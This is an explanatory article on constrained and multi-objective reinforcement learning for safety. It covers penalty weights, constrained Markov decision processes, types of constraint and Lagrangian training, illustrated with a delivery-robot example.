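# Multi-objective and constrained reinforcement learning for safety

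## Rewards, penalties and the reason to keep safety separate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. It has produced programs that play Go and Dota and controllers for simulated and real robots. The basic method makes any behaviour that earns reward more likely, whatever it does to the people or equipment nearby. Designers who care about such effects have to include safety in the training problem. They can do this by subtracting from the reward when unsafe events occur, or they can keep safety separate from the reward. Two families of methods keep it separate. Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on a separate count of unsafe events, while multi-objective reinforcement learning treats safety as an objective in its own right.

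### The basic vocabulary

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its reinforcement learning tutorial, defines the standard terms. The agent acts in an environment. At each step it receives the state, a description of the world at that moment, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and the obstacles around it, the action a steering command, and the reward a positive number on arrival. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. A randomised policy gives each action a probability. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

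The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, one run of the task. Researchers often discount it by a factor γ slightly below 1, giving r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so that later rewards count for less and an endless sum stays finite. The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities make up a Markov decision process ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action). Solving it means finding the policy with the highest expected return.

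Two further quantities are central to training. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward under the current policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in that state.

Policy gradient methods improve a policy by moving its parameters θ a small step in the direction that raises the expected return J. In its usual form that direction is

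∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken at step t. The agent runs its current policy and records what it did. The update then makes each action with a positive advantage more probable and each action with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to the size of the advantage, and the cycle starts again.

The agent has to estimate its advantages, and actor-critic training uses two learned functions to do this. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts future return. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a separate update for each. The critic's update reduces the gap between its prediction at one step and the sum of the reward received and its prediction at the next step. The actor's update follows a gradient computed from the critic's estimates. A critic can predict any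 quantity that adds up over time, including future harm.

### The fixed penalty

To bring safety in, the designer first needs a cost, a second number that records unsafe events at each step. A common choice is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The default method then subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight w, and the agent trains on

r − w × cost

as if this were the reward all along. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) describes such penalties as a common approach to safety, and their appeal is practical. The result is an ordinary reward, so every existing algorithm accepts it unchanged. Constrained methods were long more demanding. Many of them required an explicit policy network, which Q-learning, a family of algorithms that learns only action values, does not have.

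Penalties also accumulate. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) describes the standard reward for a simulated humanoid that has to walk forward. The reward increases with forward speed, includes a bonus for staying upright, and subtracts separate penalties for energy use and hard impacts with the floor. Each term has its own coefficient. Roy, Girgis and colleagues argue in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL* that this does not scale, because every new requirement adds a term that the designer has to balance against all the others.

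### A delivery robot with two routes

A delivery robot can take two routes to the same address. The fast route earns a reward of 10 per trip, with 0.2 expected collisions per trip. The slow route earns 6, with 0.01 expected collisions. Without a penalty for collisions, the robot learns to take the fast route.

With a penalty of weight w, the fast route scores 10 − 0.2w and the slow route scores 6 − 0.01w. The slow route earns 4 fewer points of reward but has 0.19 fewer collisions, so it scores higher when w exceeds 4/0.19, or about 21. If a designer sets w at 30, the slow route scores 5.7 and the fast route scores 4, so the designer gets the slow route.

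Suppose all rewards double, perhaps because the firm raised its delivery fee or an engineer rescaled the numbers to help the network learn. Without a penalty, the ranking of policies by return would stay the same. But with the penalty, the fast route now earns 20 and the slow one 12, a gap of 8, so the slow route wins only when w exceeds 8/0.19, or about 42. At the old weight of 30, the fast route scores 14 and the slow one 11.7. Although only the rewards have changed, the robot goes back to one collision in five trips.

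OpenAI used a similar example when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for safe learning. In the example, a self-driving car earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. OpenAI proposed that the designer instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training procedure raise the fine until the car meets it.

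The robot's threshold is easy to calculate because both routes and their collision rates are known in advance. In a real task the agent discovers its options during training, so the designer cannot list them beforehand. Ray, Achiam and Amodei raise this objection to fixed penalties in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), arguing that a designer has no way to convert a desired level of safety into the right weight, or to check the conversion, before running the algorithm. They also object that a fixed weight does nothing to secure safety while the agent is still learning, even if the final policy is safe. This matters most for agents that learn in the real world. Ray and his co-authors acknowledge that the constrained formulation does not automatically solve this problem either, because it defines which policies are acceptable but does not by itself provide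 a way to stay among them during training.

### Fixed weights in experiments

The sensitivity in the robot example also appears in trained systems. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost whenever it left a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot maximised reward but incurred massive costs. With a weight of 5, it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward. Any useful weight lay in the narrow range between 1 and 5.

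Tessler and his co-authors tested whether a penalty weight that suits one robot also suits another. They trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque, a stand-in for motor wear, under 25%. They subtracted torque times a fixed weight from the reward, and tried several weights. The table gives their reported average torque, followed by the reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 |
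|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 14.3%, 329.4 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.87%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 16.7%, 957.2 |

A weight of 0.1 works well for the Ant, which meets the limit and keeps most of its reward. The same weight leaves the HalfCheetah with no reward, and the Humanoid and the Swimmer still over the limit. The Walker2d needed no penalty. The Humanoid's torque is higher at weight 100 than with no penalty. A larger weight could never produce a higher cost if training always found the best policy for a given weight, but training is not guaranteed to do so. The grid of weights is also coarse. Apart from those in the table, Tessler and his co-authors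 tried only 0.00001, which broke the limit on all six robots. A finer search might have found a decent weight for most of them.

Such a search takes computation and must be repeated for each task. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) reports a similar comparison on five control tasks and finds no weight that is good for all five. Weights of 0.1 or less tended to give high reward and frequent violations, while weights from 1 to 100 tended to give low reward and few violations. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020), the task was driving on a multi-lane road among 20 to 80 other vehicles, with one penalty for changing lanes and another for straying from the right-hand lane. Finding the two penalty weights took a random search over 50 configurations.

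Setting the weight very high for safety also has drawbacks. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) warns that too heavy a penalty can keep the agent from exploring enough to learn the task, while too light a penalty leaves it dangerous. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large coefficients can make the gradient estimates noisier and the final behaviour overly cautious.

### When a penalty is enough

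A fixed penalty works well in some settings, such as when harm has a known price in the same currency as the reward. If a collision costs the firm 30 in repairs and nothing else, and the delivery fee doubles, then the fast route has become more profitable and the robot is right to take it. The problem described above arises when the designer has an acceptable rate of harm in mind but has to express it as a price.

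Another is where the agent can avoid danger altogether. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats unsafe states as traps: once the agent enters one, it stays there and receives −C at every step. Consider an action that leads straight into a trap. It yields at most the highest possible reward, r_max, once, and −C ever after. A safe action leaves the agent able to collect at least the lowest possible reward, r_min, at every step for good. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that the safe action is always better if

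C > ((1 − γ) r_max − r_min) / γ

The bound doubles when the rewards double, just as the robot's threshold did. But a designer who knows the range of the rewards can calculate a large enough penalty before training starts, which partly answers Ray and his co-authors. The argument holds only if some course of action is safe for ever, and the delivery robot has none, since even the slow route brings occasional collisions.

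*ROSARL* (2023) drops the requirement of perfect safety. It derives the smallest penalty for which an optimal policy minimizes the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and gives an algorithm that estimates this penalty during training. In its continuous control experiments, agents trained this way solved the tasks while avoiding unsafe states, whereas earlier methods often broke their safety constraints. This removes the need to tune the penalty by hand, but it makes the lowest possible risk the goal, which is often more caution than anyone wants. If the delivery robot could also refuse a trip, with no reward and no collisions, any weight above 600 would keep it in the depot, where the risk of collision is lowest. A firm that can tolerate one collision in fifty trips needs a way to specify that limit.

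### Two alternatives and their origin

The first alternative is to set a limit on expected cost, say 0.02 collisions per trip, and find the policy with the highest reward that stays within it. The second is to treat safety as a separate objective and add a rule for ranking it against the task. For instance, the rule could always put fewer collisions first and use reward only to choose between equally safe routes. With either method, the delivery robot takes the slow route, even after the rewards double.

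The first of these ideas is much older than deep learning. It comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run queues, inventories and networks efficiently. Cyrus Derman and Arthur Veinott's short note *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972) gives an algorithm for minimising a system's long-run average cost under constraints on how often it visits each state and takes each action. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gave the subject a unified theory and remains the standard reference. The constraints in this literature mostly concerned quality of service. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that carry voice, video and data together, where the operator may guarantee a customer bounds on delay and data loss and must manage traffic to meet them.

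For small problems with known transition probabilities, linear programming could find the best policy within the limits. A robot controlled by a neural network has too many states for this method, and its transition probabilities are usually unknown. Researchers began applying constraints to deep reinforcement learning in earnest between 2017 and 2019. Achiam and colleagues presented their 2017 algorithm as the first general-purpose one with guarantees of near-compliance at every training update. In 2018, Tessler and colleagues introduced a method that adjusts the penalty weight during training. In 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for research on safe exploration, and released Safety Gym, in which every environment reports reward and cost as separate numbers. The field has largely adopted this proposal. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement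 Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the constrained Markov decision process as the prevalent formalism.

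## Safety as a limit: constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost and a limit to an ordinary Markov decision process. The ordinary process has states s, actions a, probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving from one state to the next, a reward r(s, a), a discount factor γ and a distribution μ from which the first state comes. The CMDP adds a cost c(s, a) at each step and a cost limit d. A policy π then has both an expected return and an expected cost:

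J_r(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

J_c(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The task is to maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d. If there are several costs, each has its own limit. A policy is feasible if it stays within every limit.

Under this definition, a policy slightly over the limit is infeasible, however much reward it earns. Among feasible policies, only reward counts, so a policy that just meets the limit ranks above a nearly harmless one if it earns slightly more reward.

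### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

The textbook method for an ordinary decision process with a fixed number of steps is backward induction, which finds the best action in every state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the start. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) explains that this no longer works with a cost limit, because the optimal policy may have to randomise. A more intuitive obstacle is that whether the agent can take a risky action late in the episode and stay within the limit depends on how much cost it incurs everywhere else.

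The way round this is to change the unknown. Instead of looking for a policy directly, the solver looks for the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to 1. Expected return and expected cost are now simple weighted sums, because each visit to a pair (s, a) contributes the same reward and cost whenever it happens:

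(1 − γ) J_r = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

(1 − γ) J_c = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a)

Some tables of numbers x correspond to no policy, since the agent cannot be in a state more often than it arrives there. A second set of equations, one per state, rules these out:

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

The left side is how often the agent is in s, and the right side is how often it starts there or moves there. Any non-negative x that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy.

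The problem is now a linear programme: maximise Σ x r, subject to the equations above and to Σ x c ≤ (1 − γ)d. Standard solvers handle such problems efficiently when the states and actions are few enough to list. Because of the factor (1 − γ), a limit of 5 on total discounted cost becomes a limit of 0.05 in the programme when γ = 0.99.

The solver recovers the policy by setting the probability of action a in state s to x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, a') over all actions a'. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the same division to prove that policies don't need memory here. Applied to the occupancy measure of any policy, including one that depends on the past, the division gives a policy that depends only on the current state and has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same return and cost.

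### The delivery robot under a limit

The delivery robot makes one decision per trip, so its occupancy measure comes down to the share p of trips on the fast route. The fast route earns 10 with 0.2 expected collisions, and the slow one earns 6 with 0.01. With a limit of d = 0.05 collisions per trip, the programme is to maximise 10p + 6(1 − p) subject to

0.2p + 0.01(1 − p) ≤ 0.05

The limit allows p to rise to 0.04/0.19, or about 21%, and the robot then earns about 6.84 per trip. A robot that must always take the same route earns at most 6, because always taking the fast route breaks the limit. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change the 21% share, which depends only on the collision rates and the limit. Even under the stricter limit of 0.02, the best policy takes the fast route on about 5% of trips, unless the designer rules out mixing and the robot must always take the slow route.

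Even in large problems, an optimal policy needs to mix two actions in at most one state. A linear programme always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero entries than constraints, and here there is one constraint per state plus one for the cost limit. Each state the agent visits needs a non-zero entry for at least one action, which leaves at most one spare entry for a second action. Each further cost limit can add one more spare entry. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) makes the same counting argument for a related problem with a tail-risk objective.

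### Dependence on the start

In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy is best from every starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example where this fails under a cost limit. An agent starts in either the left or the right state, and only its first step counts. In the left state, it can stay for a reward of 0 or move right for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right state, it receives a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which acts as a safety credit. The expected cost must not exceed 0.

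If half of all episodes start on the left, the credits from the right offset every move, and the agent should always move. If three quarters start on the left, the credits offset only a third of the moves. If all episodes start on the left, the agent should never move. The best behaviour in the left state therefore depends on how often the agent starts elsewhere. A policy can also meet its limit in training and break it in use, even though the environment has not changed. For example, the policy that always moves has an expected cost of 0 when half the episodes start on the left and 0.5 when three quarters do.

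A related difficulty arises within an episode. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse an example that Haviv published in 1996. The process must spend no more than 12.5% of its time in bad states. From the start it goes with equal probability to a region with no reward, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, or to a state y, where the agent chooses between two options. Option a earns 10 per step, while option b earns 20 per step but spends 10% of the time in bad states. Choosing b would bring the overall rate to 15% (half of 20% plus half of 10%), so the agent has to choose a. Yet an agent that started at y could choose b, meet the same limit and earn twice as much.

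Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal at y once the limit there accounts for what the other branch has used up, leaving 5%. They concede that this may not satisfy Haviv, since an agent at y already knows that it will not enter the bad region. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) resolves the example by instead constraining a measure of risk that stays consistent as the episode unfolds.

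The opposite case is more worrying for safety. Chong and colleagues point out that the adjusted limit can become unreasonably loose in states the agent seldom reaches. Suppose the limit is 0.05 collisions per trip, 1% of trips pass through a certain junction, and the other trips average 0.04. The policy can then average 1.04 collisions per trip through that junction and still meet the overall limit.

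### Policies without dice

Designers often want a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds that customers will ask who is accountable for a random decision and how to explain it. Controlled pseudorandom numbers would make the decision reproducible but would not answer either question.

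Ruling out randomness reduces reward, as it did for the robot, and makes the computation much harder. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with a single limit on expected cost, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Finding any deterministic policy that meets a single limit is still easy, because the solver can minimise the cost as an ordinary objective, but finding one that meets two limits is NP-hard.

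*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that finding a feasible deterministic policy is hard by relating it to a classic hard problem, deciding whether a round trip through N towns joined by one-way roads can visit every town exactly once. The towns are states, the roads are actions, and the agent gets one point each time it leaves its home town. A deterministic policy that returns home every m steps collects a discounted total of 1/(1 − γᵐ). Two constraints, a lower limit and an upper limit, require the total to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ). A deterministic policy can meet both only if it first returns home after exactly N steps, having visited every town once. Any method that could find a feasible deterministic policy would therefore also solve the round-trip problem.

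However, McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a deterministic policy within a single expected-cost limit, with a return as close to the best as the designer asks. When states and actions are continuous, deterministic policies are sufficient, as *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes. Intuitively, a fine detail of the state can replace the random choice. For example, a robot that took the fast route whenever its departure time fell in certain fractions of a second would be deterministic but would still mix the routes.

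Another option is to train a randomised policy and switch off the randomness for deployment, a practice that *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses. This can break the safety limit. If the robot's limit were 0.15 collisions per trip, its best policy would take the fast route on about 74% of trips. If it always took that policy's most likely action, the robot would take the fast route every time and have 0.2 collisions per trip.

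Randomisation is a minor issue in deciding whether the delivery robot's policy is acceptable. A fixed timetable that sends every fifth trip by the fast route involves no chance, earns 6.8 per trip and causes 0.048 collisions per trip. Under either policy, a pedestrian hit on a fast trip could object that the firm gave up a route twenty times safer to gain four points of reward. The objection applies to the limit, which allows five collisions per hundred trips, and the optimal policy uses the full allowance. A firm that would be embarrassed by this objection should lower d, since at 0.01 the robot takes the slow route every time.

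Randomised policies are harder to defend where each decision has to be justified to the person it affects, as in medicine. In these settings, a deterministic policy may be preferable despite its lower reward.

### What an average can hide

A more serious weakness of a limit on expected cost is that it can allow rare, severe accidents. Suppose cost measures the damage a robot does in a day, and the limit is 1. Policy A scuffs a kerb once a day, at a cost of 1. Policy B does no damage on 199 days out of 200, but on the remaining day it has an accident with a cost of 180, so its expected cost is 180/200 = 0.9. Both policies meet the limit, and B looks safer because its expected cost is lower. If B also earns slightly more reward, it is the correct solution of the CMDP.

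The limit does give some protection. Because costs are never negative here, an average of at most 1 means that at most 1 day in 180 can have a cost of 180 or more. Policy B is close to that worst case. A designer could lower the limit until accidents were rare enough, but guaranteeing at most one such day in 100,000 would require a limit of 0.0018, and the harmless policy A would be ruled out long before the limit got that low.

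Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, make the same criticism of expected-cost limits and instead study a chance constraint, which requires the total cost of an episode to stay within d with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, the designer might require that at most 1% of days cost more than 10. Policy B also satisfies this constraint, because its accidents happen on only 0.5% of days. If each accident cost 18,000, B would violate the expected-cost limit but still satisfy the chance constraint, which limits how often the cost exceeds 10 but not by how much.

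Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share α of episodes, so it reflects both frequency and severity. For policy B, the worst 1% of days are half accidents and half clean days, so its CVaR at 1% is 90, against 1 for policy A. A limit of 10 rules out B. The result depends on α, because over the worst 10% of days B averages only 9 and would pass. As α grows to 100%, CVaR becomes the ordinary average, and as α shrinks to zero, it approaches the worst case.

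### The kinds of constraint

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) identifies seven common ways to write a safety constraint. The table groups them and adds the chance constraint on total cost and the CVaR limit. "Almost surely" means with probability 1.

| Constraint | Requirement | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | Average total per episode at most d | Disastrous episodes, if the others make up for them |
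| Expected cost at each step | Average cost at step t at most dₜ, for every t | The same, one step at a time |
| Probability of failure | Agent ever enters an unsafe state with probability at most δ | Failures of any severity in a share δ of episodes |
| Chance constraint on total cost | Total exceeds d with probability at most δ | Totals of any size in a share δ of episodes |
| CVaR | Average total over the worst share α at most d | Extreme episodes rare enough to average out within that share |
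| Almost-sure total | Total at most d in every episode | Spending the whole allowance in one step |
| Almost-sure limit at each step | Cost at most d at every step | Small costs that add up without end |

Different applications call for different kinds of limit. Kushwaha and colleagues give robot arm torque as an example that needs a limit at every step, because exceeding the limit once can damage the hardware. Spacecraft landing suits a bound on the probability of failure, and CVaR is usually used in portfolio management.

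### Which constraints convert into which

A limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, one of the seven forms in the survey, converts exactly to an expected-cost limit with a cost of 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. If the first failure ends the episode and costs are not discounted, the expected cost equals the probability of failure. Discounting breaks this equality. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the discounted cost, so a limit of 0.01 would allow 2.7% of episodes to fail at that step.

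When an episode continues after a failure, the conversion is approximate but conservative. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so keeping that expected number below δ also keeps the probability below δ. However, this constraint can be stricter than necessary. If a robot that strays into a danger zone spends 20 steps there on average, a limit of 0.01 on expected steps allows it to stray in only 0.05% of episodes, rather than 1%.

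A limit on total cost can also become a limit at each step, which Wachi and colleagues achieve by tracking the remaining budget. If an episode's total cost is limited to 10 and the agent has already incurred 7, the next step may add at most 3. This is practical for an almost-sure limit, because the agent can observe its remaining budget and treat it as part of the state. The conversion is less useful for an expected-cost limit, because the threshold at each step is the average budget left under the policy in question. The threshold therefore changes with the policy, and the designer cannot write it down in advance.

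*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies a stricter requirement, that the total cost so far stay within the budget at every step with probability 1. This differs from limiting only the final total when costs can be negative. Refueling a car is a negative cost, for example, so a car could meet a limit on the final total and still run out of fuel on the way. Under the stricter requirement, an agent that cannot remember the cost it has incurred may do arbitrarily badly, because it has to be either too cautious or too reckless. If it can remember, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Computing such a policy is NP-hard in general, because the problem includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. The paper therefore also gives efficient algorithms whose policies may exceed the budget by a small chosen margin.

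A policy that meets a weak requirement may not meet a stricter one. McMahan and Zhu prove that policies optimal under expected-cost or chance constraints can violate an anytime limit by an arbitrarily large amount, and that shrinking the budget to compensate can sacrifice an arbitrarily large amount of reward. By contrast, an almost-sure limit of d on the total guarantees every other limit on the total with the same d. A CVaR limit of d guarantees that the average is at most d and that at most a share α of episodes exceeds d.

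Chance and CVaR constraints generally do not fit the linear programme because they depend on how costs are spread across episodes. An occupancy measure records how often the agent scuffs a kerb, but not whether a hundred scuffs happen in one episode or in a hundred. Lu and Yi recover a step-by-step calculation by adding a rounded version of the remaining budget to the state. The probability of overspending from one state and budget is then the average of the probabilities at the next state and budget. The calculation can work backwards from the end, where the probability is 1 if the budget is gone and 0 otherwise. They round budgets down and costs up, so the answer errs towards caution. For problems with few possible successors to each state, they prove that the reward term in the number of samples needed for learning need be no larger than in an ordinary decision process. Their result assumes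 a planner that can solve the resulting optimisation, which may take very long.

### What "hard" means

Researchers often call a constraint "hard", but they can mean several different things. In a CMDP, the limit is hard in that no amount of reward can justify violating it, but it applies to the expected total, so a single episode may exceed it by any amount. An almost-sure limit on the total rules out such episodes, and an almost-sure limit at each step also rules out violations at individual steps.

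Enforcing even a per-step limit requires looking ahead. A car ten metres from a wall at motorway speed has not yet hit anything, but no action can prevent the crash. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) criticise CMDP methods for bounding only expected cumulative cost. They define safety by the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, whatever disturbances occur. A policy is safe if it never leaves this set.

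Such guarantees are possible only where the environment allows them. Both of the delivery robot's routes carry some risk of collision, so if it must avoid collisions almost surely, it cannot deliver anything. Guarantees about the final policy also tell us little about safety during training. According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms that limit totals usually aim to meet those limits only once learning has converged, while algorithms that apply limits at each step more often try to guarantee safety during learning as well.

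The expected-cost limit remains the most popular choice mainly because it is convenient. Expected costs add up over time just as rewards do, so when both use the same discount factor, the value of the combined signal r − λc is the value of the reward minus λ times the value of the cost. Ordinary algorithms can then learn from the combined signal, as they do with a fixed penalty, but some method is needed for setting the weight λ.

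## Lagrangian methods: learning the weight on safety

With a fixed penalty, the agent trains on r − w × cost and the designer has to find w. Lagrangian methods keep the combined reward but adjust the weight, now written λ, during training. The weight rises while the agent's expected cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) notes that a fixed weight is the special case in which λ never changes. The paper studies robustness to corrupted observations, where designers also find a weight by trying many values, and replaces that search with a learned λ.

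### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian of a CMDP combines the return, the cost and the limit in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push L down without end by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J_r. Maximising L against this opponent is therefore the same problem as the CMDP:

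max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

Reversing the order, so that λ is chosen before the policy, makes the problem easier. For a fixed λ, λd is a constant, so finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. The value of L at that policy, g(λ), is called the dual function. It is an upper bound on the best return within the limit, because any policy that meets the limit has L at least as large as J_r. Minimising g over λ gives the tightest of these bounds.

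This minimisation is simple because g is the maximum of many straight lines in λ, and such a function is convex, with no false minima. Its slope at λ is d − J_c, where J_c is the cost of the best policy for that λ. Moving downhill with step size η gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

This procedure is called dual descent, or dual ascent when the original problem is a minimisation. A CMDP with several limits has one multiplier for each limit.

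For the delivery robot with a limit of 0.05 collisions per trip, L is 10 − 0.15λ on the fast route and 6 + 0.04λ on the slow one. The lines cross at λ = 4/0.19, or about 21.05, where both equal 6.84, the return of the best mix of routes that meets the limit.

The multiplier also measures how much extra reward a slightly looser limit would allow. If the firm raised the limit by 0.01 collisions per trip, the robot could take the fast route on another 5.3% of trips and earn 0.21 more, so at the margin one collision is worth 21.05 points of reward. Kushwaha and colleagues likewise describe λ as a price, which is high when the agent has to give up a lot of reward to reduce cost. If all rewards double, λ doubles too, and the update finds the new value without the designer's help.

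### The training loop

The standard version is PPO-Lagrangian. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. PPO multiplies each action's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1. PPO-Lagrangian repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and cost at every step.
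2. Average the totals over the batch to estimate the expected return and the expected cost.
3. Estimate two advantages for each recorded action, A_r for reward and A_c for cost, and combine them as (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ).
4. Update the policy with PPO on the combined advantage.
5. Add η times the estimated violation, J_c − d, to λ, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.

Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.1. At λ = 10, the combined advantage is 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 1, so PPO makes the action more likely. At λ = 30, it is 2 − 30 × 0.1 = −1, so PPO makes the action less likely.

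*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) is the source of the division by 1 + λ. Without it, a large λ would produce very large policy updates and destabilise learning. The paper also uses separate critics for reward and cost, because λ can change quickly and a single critic for the combined reward would have to keep relearning its predictions.

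According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods dominate safe reinforcement learning among algorithms that do not learn a model of the environment. The same update for λ also works with algorithms other than PPO. SAC-Lagrangian, for example, needs fewer samples because it reuses old data, but its value estimates are biased and its policy updates are less steady than PPO-Lagrangian's.

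### The loop on the delivery robot

Suppose that at each iteration the robot finds the best route for the current λ, measures that route's collision rate exactly, and updates λ with a step size of 50. The fast route's collision rate is 0.15 over the limit, so an iteration that picks it adds 7.5 to λ. The slow route's rate is 0.04 under the limit, so an iteration that picks it subtracts 2.

| Iteration | λ | Fast route, 10 − 0.2λ | Slow route, 6 − 0.01λ | Route taken | Change in λ |
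|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Fast | +7.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.93 | Fast | +7.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 | 5.85 | Fast | +7.5 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 5.5 | 5.78 | Slow | −2 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 5.9 | 5.80 | Fast | +7.5 |
| 6 | 28 | 4.4 | 5.72 | Slow | −2 |
| 7 | 26 | 4.8 | 5.74 | Slow | −2 |

From iteration 5 onward, λ repeats a 19-iteration cycle in which the robot takes the fast route for four iterations and the slow route for 15. These proportions follow from the step sizes, because λ can stay in a bounded range only if its rises and falls cancel, which requires a long-run share of fast iterations of 2/9.5, or about 21%. This is the optimal mix, and over the whole cycle the robot averages exactly 0.05 collisions per trip. But each iteration uses only one route, so stopping training at a random point in the cycle carries a 21% chance of deploying a robot with four times the permitted collision rate.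 Otherwise the deployed robot always takes the slow route, which is safe but earns 12% less than the optimal mix.

Reducing the step size to 5 keeps λ much closer to 21.05, but the robot still switches between routes in the same proportions.

### Why the right weight does not give the right policy

Stopping λ at 21.05 would not be enough for the loop to succeed. At that value, both routes and every mix of them score 5.79 on the combined reward, so an agent trained on that reward has no reason to choose the 21% mix over any other policy, including always taking the fast route. At any other λ, the agent strictly prefers one of the two pure routes.

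*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob plays each option a third of the time, every strategy gives her the same expected winnings. But Bob can exploit any strategy of hers except playing each option a third of the time. Similarly, of the policies that maximise the combined reward, the right one for the CMDP is the one that gives no reason to change λ.

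*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example. An agent moves between a central room and two side rooms. From the centre it must enter a side room, and from a side room it can stay or return to the centre. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each side room, and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. The agent can solve the problem by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two options.

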